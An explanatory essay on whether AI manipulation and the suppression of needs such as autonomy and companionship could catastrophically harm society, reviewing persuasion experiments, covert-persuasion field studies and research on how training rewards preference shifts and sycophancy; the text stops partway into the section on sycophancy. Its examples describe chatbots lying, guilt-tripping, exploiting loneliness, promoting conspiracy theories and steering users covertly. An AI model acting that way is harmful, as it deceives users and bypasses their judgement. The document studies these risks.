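# AI manipulation and the suppression of basic human needs as a catastrophic risk to society

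## What the argument claims and the concepts it uses

AI manipulation and the suppression of basic human needs is a proposed way that artificial intelligence (AI) could catastrophically damage a society without killing anyone. On this view, AI systems influence people so effectively, and take over so much of what people used to do for themselves and each other, that people lose control over their lives, abilities they once had and much of their contact with other people. They may not mind these losses. Companies and governments that no longer depend on people have little reason to repair the damage, which eventually becomes irreversible.

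Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp gives an unusually pure version. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines a future AI that is better than people at most things and acts in humanity's best interests. People hand it one decision after another, because their own choices turn out worse, and they lose the skill of deciding. The whole species ends up under something like a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian runs the affairs of an adult who cannot. Nobody in Krook's story is malicious. Other versions give a larger part to companies and governments that manipulate people for profit or control. Six premises cover the common ground:

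1. AI systems can strongly influence what people believe and choose.
2. The owners of these systems gain from that influence, or training produces it without anyone asking for it.
3. People who rely on the systems go without things they need.
4. They may stop noticing the lack, or stop objecting to it.
5. Institutions lose their reasons to respond to people's needs.
6. The result cannot be reversed.

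Later sections test these premises in turn. All six are much less likely to be true together than any one is alone. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it (an invented figure), the chance that all six are true would be about 12 per cent. But the argument could still hold if some premises failed. In Krook's version, convenience plays the role that premises 1 and 2 give to influence, so weak evidence on manipulation would not refute it. Premises 5 and 6 are harder to do without, because what remains is then a serious social problem of the kind that societies sometimes correct.

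Most of the systems in question today are large language models, the technology behind chatbots and AI agents. They learn from an enormous quantity of text to predict how a passage continues, and developers then train them further with feedback. In a common method, people choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score higher with the second model. This rewards truth and usefulness only as far as the raters recognise them. If raters prefer answers that use flattery or a little pressure, training strengthens those too, so a system can learn to manipulate people even though no engineer wanted it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) raises this concern.

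"Unchecked" AI means AI whose owners face no effective law, no outside oversight and no restraint from competitors. Competition restrains a company only if customers can tell that its product harms them, and premise 4 puts in doubt whether they can. Checks of any kind matter less in Krook's version, because people give up their decisions willingly and a regulator looking for abuse would find none.

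### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Suppose a woman pays $20 a month for an AI assistant and tells it that she is thinking of cancelling.

The chatbot might reply that she used it on 19 days last month, that an $8 plan would cover that much use, and that the cancel button is under "settings". If all of this is true, the reply is persuasion, because it gives her reasons she can weigh and reject.

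It might instead reply that she will lose her saved work tonight, when the company keeps it for a year. It might say that it will be hurt if she goes. Or it might use her fear of being alone, which it learned about in earlier conversations, by asking who she will talk to in the evenings. All three replies are manipulation because they change her choice by getting around her judgement, through deception, pressure or the use of a weakness.

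Or the chatbot might lock her files until she renews. That is coercion, because the company has made leaving worse for her, and her judgement may be sound when she gives in. Manipulation does not change her options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes Joseph Raz, who writes that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

Real cases are harder to classify. A company that makes a customer go through eight screens and a phone call to cancel is counting on her to get tired, though it hasn't forbidden anything or lied. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such obstacles "sludge", and they fall somewhere between manipulation and coercion. Some philosophers place all three kinds of influence on a single scale of increasing pressure, which works well for sludge but poorly for lies.

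The vocabulary also varies between fields. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion, and persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour. If an experiment using these definitions finds that a model "persuaded" people, the model may have used good reasons, tricks or both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, reserves the term "rational persuasion" for the honest kind, and acknowledges that harmful manipulation is difficult to distinguish from legitimate influence.

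Philosophers agree far more about clear cases of manipulation than about how to define it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. This definition covers a chatbot that quietly exploits what it knows about a user's loneliness, but not one that tells the user its feelings are hurt, because guilt trips, like nagging and peer pressure, are hard to overlook. A defender can reply that only the intention has to be hidden. This is quite a good reply for commercial chatbots. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies emotional manipulation by AI, contrasts a stated aim of helping the user with a hidden aim of selling more or keeping the customer. But the Stanford Encyclopedia also counts a teenager's nagging for a new phone as manipulation, even though the teenager hides nothing.

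Other accounts define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. On a strict reading, this would cover subliminal advertising, if it worked, and little else. It would exclude the case of the woman with the subscription, because she thinks before she decides to stay. A looser reading, which counts any non-rational influence, would include even graphic warnings about smoking and a smart outfit at a job interview.

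Joel Rudinow proposed a broader definition in 1978: a manipulator either deceives people or plays on a supposed weakness of theirs. But the definition doesn't explain why two such different methods deserve one name. Shlomo Cohen concluded in 2025 that no strict definition will work, and that manipulation is a cluster of features with no sharp boundary. Rudinow's definition still seems worth using to judge AI systems, because a useful test has to catch both deception, like the lie about the deleted files, and playing on a weakness, like the remark about lonely evenings.

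These accounts were developed for human beings, who usually intend to influence the people they manipulate. It is much less clear whether a chatbot intends anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out notifications and layouts and keeps whatever holds users longest. It could easily settle on a design that would count as manipulative if a person had chosen it. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the same problem about generated text that misleads people with no identifiable human intention behind it. One could hold that manipulation requires intent, but that requirement is hard to apply even to people. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her and makes them feel guilty without consciously intending to. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation by a kind of carelessness, in which the influencer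 disregards whether the method shows the target any real reasons. His account fits a company that trains a system to retain customers and never asks how the system does it.

Carroll and colleagues work with four criteria, each of which the subscription case can illustrate:

- **Incentives.** Does changing the user's mind raise the score that the system receives in training? A system can have such an incentive and never act on it.
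- **Intent.** Does the system behave as though it picks its words for their effect on her? Outsiders can judge this only from behaviour, usually by comparing what it does in different situations.
- **Covertness.** Is she unaware of how it is trying to change her? This comes in degrees, and an expert might see through what a novice would not.
- **Harm.** Does she end up worse off? Answering that takes a standard for what is good for her.

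Their own definition uses the first three, incentive, intent and covertness, but not harm. They propose that a system manipulates if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. The "as if" avoids having to decide whether machines have minds. Leaving out harm is reasonable because people sometimes manipulate others for their good, as when someone uses a guilt trip to keep a friend from going back to an abusive partner. But the argument about catastrophe needs a standard of harm that does not depend on whether the user complains, and basic needs are supposed to supply one.

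### Autonomy and basic needs

Autonomy is a person's ability to run their life by values and reasons they accept as their own. Krook, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, connects it with second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. A system that satisfied his craving while weakening his wish to be rid of it would make him less autonomous, even though it gave him what he wanted.

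Autonomy does not require self-sufficiency. People learn how to choose from other people, and Gough (2014), in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, holds that autonomy presupposes interdependence. Taking advice from an AI system is therefore a loss of autonomy only when the person can no longer judge the advice or act against it.

The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. She argues that the target still makes her own choice, and that much manipulation is harmless or even valuable. Her best example is courtship. One reply is that false beliefs and pressure make people worse at achieving their chosen goals, which is a loss of autonomy in an ordinary sense. Another is that two people in a courtship can each manipulate the other, so their position is very different from that of a company whose system talks with millions of customers.

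A person needs something if going without it would seriously harm them, whatever they believe or desire. A diabetic who has never heard of insulin still needs it. In *Physical Health and Autonomy*, a chapter of their book *A Theory of Human Need*, Doyal and Gough (1991) understand serious harm as a fundamental and lasting impairment of a person's participation in society. They name two basic needs, physical health and autonomy, because people require both whatever their goals are. They divide autonomy into two levels. The lower level requires mental health, an understanding of one's own culture and some real opportunities to act. The higher level, critical autonomy, is the capacity to question that culture's rules and work with others to change them. A population could lose critical autonomy and still work, shop and chat competently, which is roughly the situation premise 4 describes.

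Having more of something else also does not make up for an unmet need. Gough notes that more education does not help a starving person, and by the same logic no amount of entertainment compensates for lost autonomy. Customer satisfaction does not show that needs are met, because people unconsciously adjust their preferences to the options they have. Krook's example is the slaveholders of the American South, who defended slavery by saying that the slaves were happy. He answers that people deprived of freedom cannot be truly happy. His argument then depends on showing that every such person who seems content is actually unhappy, which may not be possible. Doyal and Gough's theory allows a safer answer, that a person without autonomy suffers serious harm even if their happiness is real.

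Anyone who claims to know what other people need, whatever they say they want, can be accused of paternalism or of treating one culture's values as universal. Gough (2003), in *Lists and thresholds*, replies that tuberculosis disables people in every culture, whatever they call it, and that severe depression brings hopelessness and lack of energy across very different societies. He also reports the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's answer that insisting on respect for people's choices already means holding that everyone should have the chance to think and choose for themselves. Her answer is a strong defence of autonomy as a need, but a weaker one of companionship, where it is harder to say how much anyone requires.

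Self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, treats companionship as a basic need. In *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, Deci and Ryan (2000) name autonomy, competence and relatedness (close ties with others) as innate needs. They count something as a need if people do badly without it, and they assert that nobody develops well if any of the three is neglected, whether or not the person values it. Doyal and Gough's list also includes close relationships, but as something that supports autonomy.

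The two theories also define autonomy differently, and this difference matters more for AI. The Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Basic Psychological Needs* describes autonomy as an experience of volition, competence as an experience of effectiveness and relatedness as an experience of warmth and care. If a system steers someone without their noticing, they could still fully experience volition. They might nevertheless be badly off on Doyal and Gough's definition, which depends on whether a person can make informed choices. A questionnaire about feelings could therefore miss the harm that the argument predicts.

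### Deprivation, substitution and suppression

A need can go unmet through deprivation, substitution or suppression. Suppose an elderly man's care service replaces his evening visitor with a monitoring system. He is deprived of company, and he misses the visitor and says so. Substitution occurs if the service then gives him an AI companion, a chatbot in the role of a friend, which feels enough like company that he stops telephoning his sister, though nobody now knows him or depends on him. Suppression occurs if a year of undemanding conversation makes him find his sister tiresome, so that he no longer wants to see her or anyone else. He complains only while he is deprived, and his answers to a satisfaction survey would probably improve in the later stages.

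Deci and Ryan offer a reason to take the later stages seriously. Hungry people look harder for food the longer they go without it, but people whose psychological needs go unmet often adapt in ways that weaken their direct attempts to meet those needs, and take up substitutes that can make matters worse. They give the example of a woman who rigidly controls her own eating after others have controlled her with conditional approval. One clinical pattern is weak evidence for a claim about whole populations, but if the mechanism is general, people whose needs go unmet will not reliably protest.

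Experiments on needs and AI mostly measure mood. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents*, randomly assigned 295 people to nine groups online. In eight of the groups, an AI agent asked for help designing a messaging app, and the researchers varied whether it supported the needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness. Helping the agent reduced loneliness. Loneliness fell further, and mood improved, when the agent made people feel competent and free to refuse. To support relatedness, the agent chatted with some participants about music and films for about five minutes, but their mood improved less than that of participants who filled in a questionnaire instead. Newer models are more capable than the kind of agent used in the study, and a single session cannot show whether the agent met a need or only offered a substitute.

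Researchers do not yet share a common way to study the question. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, sorts the risks to a person's sense of self into four groups: agency and autonomy, identity and authorship, the capacity for relationships, and meaning-making. It found the work scattered across subfields with little shared vocabulary. Human and Watkins (2022) call for "needs-aware" AI, whose designers would state which needs a system should serve and check whether it serves them. They observe that machine learning relies on models in which needs have no central role, and that AI can shape what people need and how they meet those needs. They also concede that there is no agreed definition or best measure of needs, so a developer who wanted to train a system on them would not yet know what to score.

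## How well AI systems change people's minds

Researchers have tested Premise 1, that AI systems can strongly influence what people believe and choose, more than the other premises. In most of their experiments, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat for around ten minutes with a language model instructed to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. A control group either has no conversation or chats with a model about something unrelated. The effect is the difference in average agreement between the groups, in points on the scale. An effect of 10 points may mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people moved a long way, and it isn't the same as 10 per cent of people switching sides.

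### The size of the effect

The largest set of these experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. On average, the chatbots moved people's views by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and between 36 and 42 per cent of its effect remained a month later. Developers have since released more capable models than any in the study.

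Votes for well-known candidates are harder to move. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with about 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. Each person had a short conversation with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a coming national election. Americans who heard the case for Kamala Harris were 3 points more likely to say they would vote for her than those who heard the case for Donald Trump. The same comparison for Trump showed a 2-point effect. The corresponding figures were 8 and 10 points in Canada, and 9 and 6 in Poland. These figures overstate how far a chatbot moved people, because each compares people who had just heard opposite cases. From before to after the conversation, intended votes for Harris rose by only 2 points, and those for Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian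 Conservative leader, by 7. Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

Newer models have also persuaded people more effectively than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human persuaders, including elite debaters and professional canvassers, with models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, which already have stronger successors. The 6,923 participants did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win £1,000. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders did better than the models' average.

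Chatbots can change people's behaviour as well as their stated opinions. In the last of the 2026 experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. However, they found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour, so a large shift in opinion is poor evidence that people will act on it.

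This evidence supports premise 1 for people who agree to have the conversation. How worrying that is depends partly on how the models change people's minds.

### What does the persuading

A common fear is that an AI system will learn about each person and tailor its message to them. The best-known evidence comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and politics, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64 per cent of the comparisons where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it was not clearly more persuasive than they were.

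GPT-4 is now an old model, though, and larger experiments have found much smaller effects from tailoring. None of the three tailoring methods in the *Science* study added as much as 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Tailoring may still matter for an assistant that someone has used for years, because it could draw on much more information about them than a short questionnaire provides.

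Training and instructions made more difference. Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training, the further training after a model's initial learning from text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructions by up to 27 per cent. Both figures are relative increases. The 27 per cent is the rise from 8.3 points, when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could, to 10.6 points, when it was told to supply facts and evidence.

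Post-training raised a small open model's persuasive effect by about half, from roughly 6 points to 9. Researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies change minds. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made the small model as persuasive as a much larger and more expensive version of GPT-4o, so persuasive AI may not stay limited to a few rich companies. Size alone helped less, since using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points.

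The more persuasive versions made more factual claims. Techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The 2026 experiments tested whether factual claims explained the models' persuasiveness. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the models wrote nearly 300 words in under a second. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models were no more persuasive than the debaters, who by then had practised against them. People also enjoyed talking to the slower version less, so the drop in claims may not fully explain the drop in persuasiveness. But the ratings that fell most were for the strength of the arguments and how much people felt they had learned.

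Offering facts that people can weigh is honest persuasion, so this evidence weakens the argument about manipulation. It weakens it less if the facts are wrong, and many of them are. In the *Science* study, 62 per cent of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

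Even so, falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, its accuracy dropped slightly and its persuasiveness did not rise. The false claims more likely appear because a model trying to produce dozens of claims in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones. Readers do not filter out the false ones. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up. Someone who receives 37 claims in a quarter of an hour has little chance to weigh them anyway, so even a truthful chatbot of this kind comes closer to bypassing a person's judgement.

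### Correcting false beliefs and planting them

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 people discuss a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 over three rounds. Their belief in it fell by 16.5 points, and the effect was still present two months later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the study as an example of "arguably beneficial persuasion".

The study supports the claim that AI systems can change people's minds, since people who believe in conspiracy theories have a reputation for being hard to persuade. But it weakens the claim that this persuasion is harmful. The model persuaded participants with evidence, and their beliefs became more accurate, so they were probably better able to run their own lives.

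Conversations with AI models can strengthen false beliefs as well as weaken them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had models argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The ordinary version was about as effective in both directions. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. In the first experiment, the people whom the chatbot had misled rated its arguments more highly than the other participants did, and their trust in AI grew more.

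However, after a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. Developers could also prevent much of the effect. Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points. GPT-5.2 was allowed to invent evidence but mostly argued against the conspiracy theories anyway, so belief fell by 14 points. Accuracy is only a partial safeguard, because a model can select true facts that suggest a false conclusion. Even the most accurate quarter of the conversations in favour of a conspiracy theory raised belief in it.

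In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford still regards persuasion by facts as good news, but acknowledges pessimists' worry about an arms race to find, distort or invent facts. The experiments suggest that both outcomes are possible, and that the result depends heavily on who trains and instructs the model.

### From paid conversations to daily use

Participants in these experiments are paid to discuss a topic the researchers picked, and many know that the AI will try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) gives this as a reason to doubt that the effects on voters would appear in real campaigns. People outside a study can close the chat, and those who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot have probably already made up their minds.

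*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that measured the difference between covert and open persuasion. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they changed the assistant's instructions for a randomly chosen group. For the next eight weeks, it argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used the ordinary assistant throughout and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

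The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a ballot proposal, the hidden persuasion would equal a change of about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would equal about 21.

One reason was lack of opportunity. The assistant raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added features that nudged people towards economic topics. Even among those who did receive an argument, the estimated effect was only 0.07 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained case. On average, the group also rated its assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and was less willing to go on using it. DiGiuseppe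 and Robison (2026) show in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that models are less persuasive when people think they are biased.

These results are strong evidence against the idea of a company quietly reversing its users' political views with a hidden instruction. They are weaker evidence against other kinds of influence, because the models in the experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, had no special training in persuasion, and users had mostly not asked about the topic. A person who asks an assistant whether to leave a job or a marriage, by contrast, raises the topic and wants an answer.

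People may also find influence harder to notice when it comes through help with a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes an experiment in which 1,506 people spent five minutes writing about social media with suggestions from a biased model. Their views moved 13 points, and fewer than 30 per cent noticed the bias.

All these effects fade over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their 2026 attitude experiments five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. Neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on donations after four and a half months.

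### Elections and the sceptics' case

Manipulation campaigns that use AI certainly exist. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited systematic evidence that they are widespread or effective compared with human-made material. When AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they found little sign that people shared the results widely. Only about 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media counts as AI-generated. The report suggests several reasons why manipulation may be harder outside the laboratory. It often costs more to get a message in front of people than to write it, people have more to lose by changing a belief that matters to them, and they hear competing views. (A government that can silence the competing views is a different case.)

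During the 2024 elections, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI altered the results of that year's elections, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concludes that commentators have overestimated AI's influence on elections, and that traditional sources of influence had more effect than AI in 2024.

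Older research on political campaigns gives reason to expect that chatbots will struggle to change voters' minds, since even parties with large budgets and decades of practice barely do so. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck analysed 59 experiments on political advertising and found small effects whatever the context, message, sender or audience. Kalla and Broockman found minimal persuasive effects in 49 field experiments on campaign contact in general elections.

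A defender of premise 1 can reply that conversations are more persuasive than adverts. Lin and colleagues measured larger effects than video adverts usually have, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that four models from 2025 were more persuasive than a short video of a human advocate. The evidence from 2024 is also becoming dated, because ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 200 million to 700 million in about a year. *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) accepts that AI did not cause the catastrophe some people feared in 2024, but warns against mistaking this for stability.

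The defender's better point is that minds are unusually hard to change in a national election, because both sides campaign and many voters have firm loyalties, whereas most questions that people take to an assistant have no opposing campaign. This is a fair reply to the studies of adverts, but a weaker one to Velez and colleagues, who chose basic income because few people have settled views on it and still found that hidden persuasion had very little effect. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon warns that the larger danger is a steady erosion of trust in institutions, which could happen without any chatbot changing a vote.

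The available evidence on the US midterms of November 2026 covers how people used chatbots and does not show whether votes changed. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with Claude models in the last week of September were about elections or voting, and only about 0.01 per cent included a request for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' own platform, about 0.7 per cent of conversations in August and September concerned the midterms.

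Such percentages can mislead, because a small share of conversations may involve a large share of people. Basic income came up in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, but those conversations involved 60 per cent of the group over eight weeks. Many voters may therefore have asked a chatbot something about the midterms, although few seem to have asked it whom to vote for.

### From one conversation to a whole population

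A large effect in the laboratory can become a small one in a population. Suppose that talking to a chatbot makes people 10 percentage points more likely to vote for a candidate, that 5 per cent of voters have such a conversation, and that a third of the effect lasts until election day. Out of a million voters, 50,000 talk to the chatbot, 5,000 of them change their minds, and about 1,700 still hold the new view when they vote, which raises the candidate's share by about 0.17 points. If all 1,700 would otherwise have voted for the rival candidate, the gap between the two changes by about 0.33 points, which would reverse only a very close result.

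The next table changes one input at a time. The case with a more persuasive chatbot uses roughly the maximum effect that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025.

| Case | Shift | Voters reached | Share that lasts | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 points | 5% | one third | 0.17 points |
| More persuasive chatbot | 16 points | 5% | one third | 0.27 points |
| No fading | 10 points | 5% | all | 0.5 points |
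| Everyone reached | 10 points | 100% | one third | 3.3 points |

If AI becomes everyone's daily adviser, its reach would matter most, because reach could grow twentyfold from the starting case, while the share of the persuasive effect that lasts could at most triple. An overall effect of 3.3 points would decide many elections.

But that figure assumes the shift stays at 10 points as reach grows, and the field experiment suggests it would not. People use an everyday assistant for other things, and most never have the long argument that produced the 10-point shift. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of about 1 point, which is already an average over everyone in the group, including those who never encountered the subject. If a whole electorate had used that assistant, the overall effect on that question would have been nearer 1 point than 3.3.

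Daily use could also make it matter less that persuasive effects fade, since an AI adviser can repeat itself. Velez and colleagues saw no clear growth in the effect over eight weeks. This is some evidence against a steady build-up, but it does not show what years of advice would do.

The calculation also leaves out whether different chatbots push people in the same direction. Two campaigns with equally good chatbots would largely cancel each other out, as rival adverts do. If most people relied on assistants with the same bias, whether it was designed or an accident of training, there would be much less opposing influence. A shift of 1 point on a single policy is small, but the same assistant could be biased on hundreds of questions, including private ones that no rival campaign would contest. Velez and colleagues tested only one question. A bias across many questions would also give outside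 auditors more chances to detect it.

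## How training can teach a system to manipulate its users

Training can lead an assistant to push millions of people in one direction even if nobody intended it to. Premise 2 covers this case as well as owners who want to influence their users. A company rewards a system for clicks, ratings or time spent. The system's behaviour changes some of its users, and some of those users then click more or give higher ratings. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before the extra reward, even if the system has no plan and no idea what a person is.

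A preference shift is a change in what someone wants, caused by the system serving them. Many are harmless, as when a music service gives a listener a taste for jazz. The worrying ones improve the company's metrics by changing what a person wants in ways they would have refused at the outset.

### Clicks this week and clicks in ten weeks

Suppose a news app earns its money from clicks. One user clicks on 50 per cent of the ordinary news it shows her and on 40 per cent of the items designed to provoke outrage. Each week of outrage raises the second figure by 5 points, until it reaches 80 per cent. (All these numbers are invented.)

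A system that looks only at this week's clicks will choose ordinary news, because 50 is more than 40. It will make the same choice next week, and her tastes will stay as they were. A system that plans ten weeks ahead will choose outrage. It loses clicks for two weeks, breaks even in the third and gains in every week after that, so that outrage averages 62 per cent over the whole period. The choice depends on how far ahead the system plans:

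| Weeks planned | Ordinary news, average clicks | Outrage, average clicks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | Ordinary news |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | Ordinary news |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | Either |
| 6 | 50% | 52.5% | Outrage |
| 10 | 50% | 62% | Outrage |

Systems that plan only a short way ahead are not safe either. If a scandal filled the app with outrage for three weeks, the user's click rate would reach 55 per cent, and even a system that looked one week ahead would choose outrage from then on. Some kinds of influence are also rewarded immediately. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which raises clicks today but reduces the user's trust later. A short-sighted system chooses clickbait, and YouTube explored longer planning partly because a far-sighted system would avoid it. Carroll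 and colleagues conclude that no choice of planning period removes every incentive to influence people.

### Which wants should count

The usual mathematical model of such a system has a reward R(s, a), which depends on the situation s and the system's action a. What counts as a good result never changes. Carroll and colleagues add a third quantity, θ, which stands for everything about the person that affects how they judge the result, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. In simplified notation, a system that tries to please people at every moment maximises the expected value of this sum:

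R(s₁, a₁; θ₁) + R(s₂, a₂; θ₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T; θ_T)

What the person wants tomorrow (θ₂) depends partly on what the system does today (a₁). The system can therefore raise the total either by serving the person's wants or by replacing them with wants that score higher, and a gain from either counts the same.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure earns a reward of −100 because Bob dislikes it, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later exposure earns +100. Over three or more steps, converting Bob earns more total reward than leaving him alone. The paper also proves a more general result for simple cases in which a person's preferences can change from one set to another but not back. If the second set allows a higher average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead earns the most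 reward by causing the change.

Telling the system to give people what they really want is not enough, because what the news reader wants changes over time. By her tastes in the first week, ordinary news is better, by 50 to 40. By her tastes after ten weeks of outrage, outrage is better, by 80 to 50. By her tastes at each moment, outrage is better, by 62 to 50. More data about her clicks would not settle which of these comparisons should count, because that is a question about values.

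Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find a serious flaw in each. Serving people's original preferences can trap them in those preferences, even though this rule looks safest. A therapy chatbot that learned what a client wanted at the start might go on encouraging unhealthy thoughts that he would otherwise have come to question. The rule can also make people miserable by giving them what they asked for. It would push a man whose great ambition is to be a poet into poetry, even if he would hate the life. Serving people's final preferences is worse, because it permits any change as long as the person approves afterwards. One of the researchers' own proposals lets the system act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system. In Bob's case, this rule would not let the system do anything.

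None of this makes harm inevitable. As Carroll and colleagues point out, people help friends whose wants are changing, usually in acceptable ways, without a theory of whose wants count. But the problem undermines the common defence that recommender systems and chatbots only give people what they want.

### Incentives that designers thought they had removed

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when learning systems start to act on an incentive to change their users. They built a toy news recommender that had to predict what simulated users would click, with no reward for anything that happened later. They then added a second layer of training, in which twenty copies of the recommender learned side by side and, after every ten steps, copies of the most accurate fifth replaced the least accurate fifth.

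The users' interests then drifted faster and further, although the goal was still accurate prediction. A recommender can become more accurate by understanding its users better or by making them more predictable, and the second layer selected for accuracy however it was achieved. Only recommenders with accuracy above about 60 per cent showed the extra drift. The researchers tried moving the copies between groups of users, so that no copy could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in two very simple tests but not in the news recommender.

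Krueger and colleagues programmed their simulated users to become more interested in a topic whenever they saw it at the top of the feed, so the experiment is not evidence that real news feeds change people. It does show that a harmless-looking addition to the training can bring out an incentive the designers believed they had excluded. Companies do something similar to the second layer of training whenever they test several versions of a product and keep the one with the best figures.

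Preference shifts are hard to detect in a real product. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) points out that a feed that rarely shows someone a topic learns little about their taste for it. If the company promotes the topic and clicks rise, the promotion may have revealed an existing interest rather than created a new one. A rise in outrage clicks from 40 to 80 per cent would look the same on the company's charts in either case.

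### Why chatbots agree too much

The evidence is much better for sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering its user ahead of accuracy. Sycophancy can begin with the human raters whose choices train the reward model, a separate model that scores a chatbot's answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier research in which several commercial assistants were sycophantic and raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

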